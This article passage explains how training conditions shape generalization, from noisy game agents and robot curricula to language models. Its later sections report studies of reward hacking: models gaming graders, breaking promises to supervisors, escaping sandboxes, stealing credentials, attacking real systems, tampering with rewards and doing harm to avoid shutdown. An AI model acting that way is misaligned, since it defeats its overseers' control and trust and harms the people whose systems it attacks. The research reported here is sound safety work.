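To explain the wins and losses, Bono and colleagues recorded which combinations of state and action each agent had tried. Their difference measure, D, is the percentage of combinations that only one of the two agents had tried. If both agents tried 90 out of 100 combinations, only the noise-trained agent tried another seven, and only the clean-trained agent tried the remaining three, D is 10.

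Where the clean-trained agent won, the two agents had usually explored much the same combinations. D was higher on average where the noise-trained agent won. In a video also called *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono and Madan (2025) compare the losing agent to a tennis player who practised only the forehand indoors and then needs a backhand. An agent that stores its knowledge in a table has learned nothing about a state it has never reached, so it can only guess there.

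The paper also reports a correlation of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong between D and the gap in reward. The published version defines the gap as the clean-trained agent's reward minus the noise-trained agent's. Under that definition, positive correlations mean that clean-trained agents did better where exploration differed more, which contradicts the comparison of wins and losses. The first preprint, *Look Around!* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024), reports the same correlations but reverses the subtraction, which makes them consistent with that comparison. Most likely, the later definition has its terms reversed, but only the underlying data could confirm this.

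The relationship is modest. Squaring the correlations suggests that D accounts for about 18% of the variation in the ranking of reward gaps in Pac-Man and 7% in Pong. D may not cause the gaps either, because an agent that plays well survives longer and reaches more states. Nor can D be used to choose a training environment in advance, since measuring it requires training both agents. Bono and Madan say that nobody yet knows how to design environments that produce the effect.

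### Why noise can slow learning

A simple calculation illustrates how noise could hold an agent back. Suppose that one action is worth 1 point more than another, but that the total reward after either action varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10. After n trials of each action, the standard error of the measured difference is

√(2 × 10²/n)

Getting this down to 0.5, half the true difference, takes 800 trials of each action. If the standard deviation were 1, eight trials of each would be enough. An agent that trains for 1,000 games and meets this choice once per game cannot try both actions 800 times.

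More games might not solve the problem. Q-learning, one of the two algorithms in the experiment, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action a in each state s, and updates it after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

In this formula, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α was 0.05, so each new result moves the estimate 5% of the way towards it. If α stays fixed, older results count for less and the estimate behaves roughly like an average of the last 39 results. In the invented example, the error in the difference between the two actions settles at about 2.3 points, and the agent prefers the worse action about a third of the time, however long it trains. If the standard deviation were 1, it would almost never prefer the worse action.

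The example treats each trial as independent, though trials in real games may not be, and Bono and colleagues did not test this explanation. But the explanation does fit the way they added noise. The random numbers changed before every game, so an agent could not learn where a ghost was likely to land. In most states, the best move was probably the same with and without noise, so practice in the noisy game added little useful information and made the rewards harder to interpret. Moving the coin in CoinRun was different because it showed the agent that running right was not the goal.

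### Tests with neural networks

The researchers wrote their own small versions of the games, and most of the agents used tables instead of neural networks. A supplement reports consistent results for a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network, but only on Pac-Man. The paper still lists deep reinforcement learning and real-world environments as future work.

An earlier experiment found something similar with neural networks. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a pole on a simulated cart. They added noise to the agent's observations, its actions or the physics (by tapping the top of the pole). Agents trained without noise almost always did best, even in noisy tests. Training with any noise in the observations cut the reward to nearly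 zero.

Glossop and colleagues tested whether the agents trained with noise only needed more training. They doubled one type of agent's training from one million steps to two million, with noise in the physics, and the agents still did worse than those trained without noise. Heavy training noise slightly improved results in the noisiest tests, but not enough to match the agents trained without it. The researchers suggest that an agent may fail to learn the behaviour of the cart and of the noise at the same time.

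Noise may cause a further problem for neural networks. Noise that averages zero should cancel out over a long run, but not if the network fits its earliest experiences too closely and can then no longer correct itself. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) studied plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning from new data, in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*.

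In experiments that trained simulated bodies to walk or run, mild noise in the observations badly impaired learning on the two harder tasks, a running four-legged robot and a walking humanoid. For the four-legged robot, more noise was associated with a greater loss of plasticity, and under heavy noise the network's predictions of future reward grew out of control. Resetting the network's weights every 200,000 steps helped, and it helped more when the observations were noisier.

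On the easiest task, noise left the networks more plastic on average, so noise during training doesn't always harm a network. The study compares noise levels and training methods but doesn't put clean-trained agents into the noisy tests, so it helps explain the indoor-training effect but doesn't replicate it.

### Starting simple and adding noise later

Robot engineers already start training in simple conditions, though they usually add variation later. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), random variation in the simulator starts at zero and grows as the robot improves, so it learns basic walking first. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that large variation can make learning diverge, and its method widens the range only once the success rate is high enough. The robot hand in *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided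 Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) trains without random pushes until step 130,000, and the pushes reach full strength at step 170,000. Its observations are noisy throughout, so even its early training is only partly "indoors".

In *HORIZON*, Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of training conditions matters. They trained simulated four-legged robots under changes to motor strength, weight, balance and other physical properties. Training collapsed when it included the full range of changes from the start, because a robot that falls almost at once produces little data about how to stay up.

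Their own method widens the ranges of one group of properties at a time. If the robot can still walk under the new conditions and walks no worse under the old ones, the software saves the policy and continues. Otherwise, it returns to the last saved version and tries a smaller change or another group. An early attempt to widen the range of motor strengths failed this test, but the robot later learned to handle a much wider range.

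Training on more variety sometimes made policies worse, even when the variety was added in stages. On a test that changed seven groups of properties at once, policies trained on four of the groups succeeded 36.8% of the time, while policies trained on all seven succeeded 28.1% of the time. The policies trained on all seven did better when only the starting position, the ground contact or the distribution of the robot's mass changed. Bai and colleagues also ran their final policy, without further training, on a real robot with stilts, locked knees and added loads.

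*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that even when training succeeds, a policy trained for very different conditions may choose actions that are safe in all of them, and so move too cautiously on an ordinary robot. For precise tasks, it recommends measuring the real robot's behaviour as accurately as practical, then randomising what remains uncertain.

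A test on language-model agents compares clean, noisy and mixed training directly. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to complete simulated tasks by talking to a user and calling software tools. The noise consisted of unclear or changing requests and of tools that failed or returned incomplete or misleading results. The table shows average success on food-delivery tasks:

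| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Noise in every run | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Clean runs only | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Clean and noisy runs, fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Clean and noisy runs, rising difficulty | 21.50% | 22.25% |

The model trained only on clean runs scored 2.75 points higher in the noisy test than the one trained with noise in every run, as the indoor-training effect would predict. But judging by the scores, the test probably had about 100 tasks with four attempts each, and with so few tasks a lead of that size could be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap of more than eight points between the model trained with noise in every run and the one trained on the best mixture.

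In the best version, training began with clean runs only. The software made the noise harder and more frequent whenever the model's success on noisy runs came within five percentage points of its success on clean ones, and kept at least half the runs clean. Most of the gain over training on clean runs alone came from mixing clean and noisy runs. Gradually raising the difficulty added only 1.5 points, too little to show that the order mattered here.

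## Language models whose training in chat does not carry over to agent work

A language model changes environment when it moves from one kind of task to another, such as from chat to agent work. In chat, it answers a person's messages, while in agent work it uses tools such as a file editor, often over many steps, and software may score the result. Good behaviour in one kind of task may not carry over to the other. In one experiment, a model behaved well in ordinary conversations but attacked other organisations' computers in simulated tests that offered a score. Models can also learn to work out what the scoring process rewards and do that. This rule transfers to almost any scored task, and more varied training may make models more likely to learn it.

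### A redundant question

In 2022, Shah and colleagues gave a small example using Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher had to evaluate expressions such as j + o − 6 by asking the user for the unknown values and then giving the answer. The researchers put ten sample dialogues in the prompt, each with exactly two unknowns, and Gopher continued the pattern without any training for this task.

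Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, so it wasn't simply asking two questions every time. For 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the right answer, 8, once the user had replied, so it could do the arithmetic. Its behaviour fitted the rule "ask at least one question, then answer". That rule matches the intended one whenever something is unknown, so the ten dialogues were consistent with both. Gopher asked its question even though the prompt also contained a written instruction to give the value when all the variables were known.

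Shah and colleagues also give an example more harmful than a redundant question. OpenAI meant InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but its behaviour was consistent with the goal of being informative, even when the information was harmful.

### Good behaviour in chat and cheating in graded tasks

Developers now train language models extensively with reinforcement learning, often using an automated grader's score as the reward. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

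Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes a model trained on real coding tasks that allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat, and also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. Safety training on chat-like prompts then made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks.

This is roughly a covariate shift, because honest behaviour is right in both kinds of task and only the situations change. Training examples from conversations fit the rules "behave well" and "behave well in conversations" equally well. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating. A third remedy, inoculation prompting, uses training instructions that say the cheating is acceptable, so that a model that cheats does not also learn to break rules.

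A newer experiment shows more clearly which situations bring out the misconduct. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model at large scale on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

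The model appeared well behaved in tests that had no clear grader and no way to score highly by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research, and warn that ordinary behavioural tests would hardly reveal the problem.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model refused ordinary requests for help with serious crimes, but Anthropic could get it to comply by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. Its behavior therefore depended on whether the task appeared to be graded, which can vary within chat as well as between chat and agent work. Agent tasks may bring out more misconduct partly because they look more like the tasks on which the model was rewarded.

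Cheating does not always spread this far. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested models that were rewarded for cheating on coding tasks after character training, which gives a model a set of values and preferences. Rates of the most serious kinds of broad misconduct stayed at or below 0.5%. Rewarding cheating also had no consistent effect on how often the models lied in a test. One version lied 29.4% of the time after being rewarded for cheating, compared with 25.2% after ordinary coding training. For another version, the rates were 20.0% and 22.7%, respectively.

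Other models have come to behave worse in almost every setting. In a 2025 experiment that Astral Codex Ten describes, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful advice in ordinary conversations too. The three experiments used different models and training, so it is hard to say which difference determined how far the misconduct spread.

Qi and colleagues deliberately chose environments open to cheating, so their model got far more practice at it than a normal training run should provide. But normal training environments can also allow cheating. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026 and reviewed them. More than 10% had problems, including openings for cheating, broken tasks and incorrect settings. Anthropic did not find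 comparably dangerous behaviour in its released models.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that does what the developer wants behaves the same as one that does what the grader rewards. Researchers can tell the two models apart only when the grader rewards something the developer doesn't want, just as they had to give the maze agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line.

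*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it expects the grader to reward. The paper treats this as a property of a model in a given kind of task, so the same model may follow habits of pleasing users in ordinary chat but reason about graders in agent tasks that resemble its training.

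A user asked a late version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned explicitly that it should satisfy the grader, and it returned 4.

Prompts like this are an unreliable measure because a model may not accept a claim in its prompt, or may recognise the prompt as a test. The team instead trained models on invented articles, memos and textbooks that presented the claim as fact, as they explain in the shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

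In one comparison, the documents for the first copy of a model described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. The documents for the second copy reversed these preferences. The measure is

grader gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

R is how often a copy uses feature f, which here is list comprehensions. G_f means the grader prefers f, and D_¬f means the opposing party prefers the alternative. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

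The opposing party is necessary because a model that learns only what the grader rewards might assume that users want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues saw this in early experiments, when they trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents in which a fictional European law required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions.

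To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The unmodified model already favoured the grader, so this version had probably not fully unlearned that preference. A change in the gap during training is therefore easier to interpret than the gap's absolute size.

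The team then tested four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run that aimed to make o3 more capable and included no safety training. They fine-tuned each checkpoint 36 times, once for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on. The gaps between other parties changed much less, so later checkpoints were not simply more responsive to everything in the documents.

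The increase in reward-seeking was clear on short Python tasks and in an agent task about keeping a promise, but mixed on a set of ordinary agentic coding exercises. Højmark and colleagues suggest that some tasks may bring out less reward-seeking, or that the models may have recalled the documents less often in those tasks.

In the promise task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could not complete its work without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who demanded honesty, and the other set reversed their preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

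| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise more often than the early one when the grader rewarded finishing, but less often when it rewarded honesty. The late checkpoint could therefore look like an improvement in a test that the model took to be grading honesty. The difference between checkpoints also appeared in a second task, in which a model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports. These results come from unreleased checkpoints without safety training, so they don't show how often the public version of o3 would break a promise.

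The researchers also measured versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. For comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Learning to cheat is related to learning to follow a grader, but a model can learn a particular trick without learning a general rule about graders.

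### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

Training can spread a trait that nobody rewards if the trait tends to occur in successful attempts. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is after one round of selection is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

For each possible attempt, z is 1 if it shows the trait and 0 if not, w is the factor by which training multiplies the attempt's probability, and a bar means an average. Suppose 20% of attempts show the trait. If training multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of all others by 0.95, w̄ is 1 and the covariance is 0.04, so the trait's share rises to 24%. In a small simulation with a trait that did not affect the reward, the trait became more common when it occurred with better actions and less common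 when it occurred with worse ones. Its frequency could not change if no available action showed it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

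An invented example shows why. A model makes 10,000 training attempts, divided equally among several kinds of task. Each kind of task has a local rule that works only there, and the model starts by using this rule on 10% of its attempts at that task. It starts by using reward-seeking on 0.5% of attempts at every task. Both strategies earn a reward whenever the model uses them. At the starting rates, they would collect this many rewards:

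| Kinds of task | Rewards for each local rule | Rewards for reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 50 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 |

As the number of kinds of task grows, each local rule is practiced less, while reward-seeking is practiced in all of them. With more than 20 kinds, reward-seeking receives more rewards than any one local rule. Training would then make reward-seeking more frequent, which would increase its lead.

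If the model initially sought reward a tenth as often, the balance would shift at 200 kinds of task instead of 20. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in a mathematical toy model, where enough variety in the tasks can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. The boundary where it begins to dominate is roughly a straight line when its initial frequency and the task variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

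Højmark and colleagues expect that adding more training situations, the usual advice, may not remove reward-seeking. Placing the coin at random worked in CoinRun because an agent that always ran to the right then lost reward. But a model that seeks reward loses none in a new training task, as long as it judges correctly what the grader wants. If the grader has a flaw, such a model may even score higher than one that does the task honestly.

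The argument doesn't show that varied training is harmful overall. A comment on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic also works in many environments and is not a form of reward-seeking. Doing what the user intends can also transfer widely, so variety could favour that strategy too. Much depends on how often a model initially uses each strategy and which one scores better when they conflict. The o3 results don't settle this because they compare four checkpoints with different amounts of training, rather than narrow training with varied training.

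### Telling a model about the new situation

Like the robots and game agents, these models can remain competent while following a rule that fitted their training. But a language model starts with broad knowledge from its training text and can be told things in words. Nobody could explain to Spot's navigation policy that a slope is walkable, or tell the maze agent that the line mattered, whatever its colour. By contrast, the o3 checkpoints changed how they wrote code after training on documents about a fictional grader's preferences, without receiving any reward from that grader.

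Instructions have not reliably prevented misconduct. In one of Qi and colleagues' simulations, the model was told that its internet access was real and that every target outside the test was off limits. It still attacked another organisation's systems after describing them as real. In the case Astral Codex Ten describes, the statement about grading made the model behave worse.

An instruction can also be wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models, with their security safeguards deliberately weakened for testing, had broken into real computer systems. According to ITmedia, the instructions described the models as having no internet access, but a mistake in an outside evaluator's setup had given them access. Some fictional targets also shared their names with real websites. In its first analysis, Anthropic said the models had interpreted contrary evidence to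 fit their original assumption and had been reckless. The company now asks evaluators to state the permitted targets, actions and network limits in the prompt, and to check the test environment before starting. In its own tests, it also uses software that blocks suspicious actions.

Explaining the reasons for good behaviour during training may work better than listing rules. In an experiment described in The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, Chloe Li and colleagues in the Anthropic Fellows Program trained models on documents explaining the intended values before training them on examples of the desired behaviour. The tests gave an agent a reason to do harm to avoid being shut down. Misconduct fell from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B. Another method, deliberative alignment, reduced it to 14% and 48%. Models given only rules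 tended to reinterpret them to justify harmful actions.

Li and colleagues did not test whether this improvement would persist through reinforcement learning. *It's Just a Small Weapon* gives some reason to doubt that it would. Its models had learned preferences about cheese and in favour of America. After further training that did not reward them for going against either preference, the cheese preference stayed between 90.0% and 99.7%, but the pro-America preference ended between 18.8% and 89.0%. A broad preference may therefore weaken while a narrow one persists, although two preferences are too few to establish a rule.

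Reinforcement learning can also reward the desired behaviour directly. OpenAI researchers added to the training a small share of realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, fairness and acceptance of correction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 tests. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests of deception and reward hacking, so good behaviour carried over between subjects.

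Inoculation prompting also uses written instructions, but adds them during training. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy that can still lead to unwanted behaviour in new situations.

By December 2026, some of the newest models seldom cheated when tests gave them the chance. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which tested agents in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while models from several other developers had rates of 10% or more. Even a low rate adds up in agent work, where an agent may have many chances to cheat each day. If each chance were independent, an agent with a rate of 0.8% would have a 55% probability of cheating at least once in 100 chances, and one with a rate of 4.1% would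 have a 98% probability.
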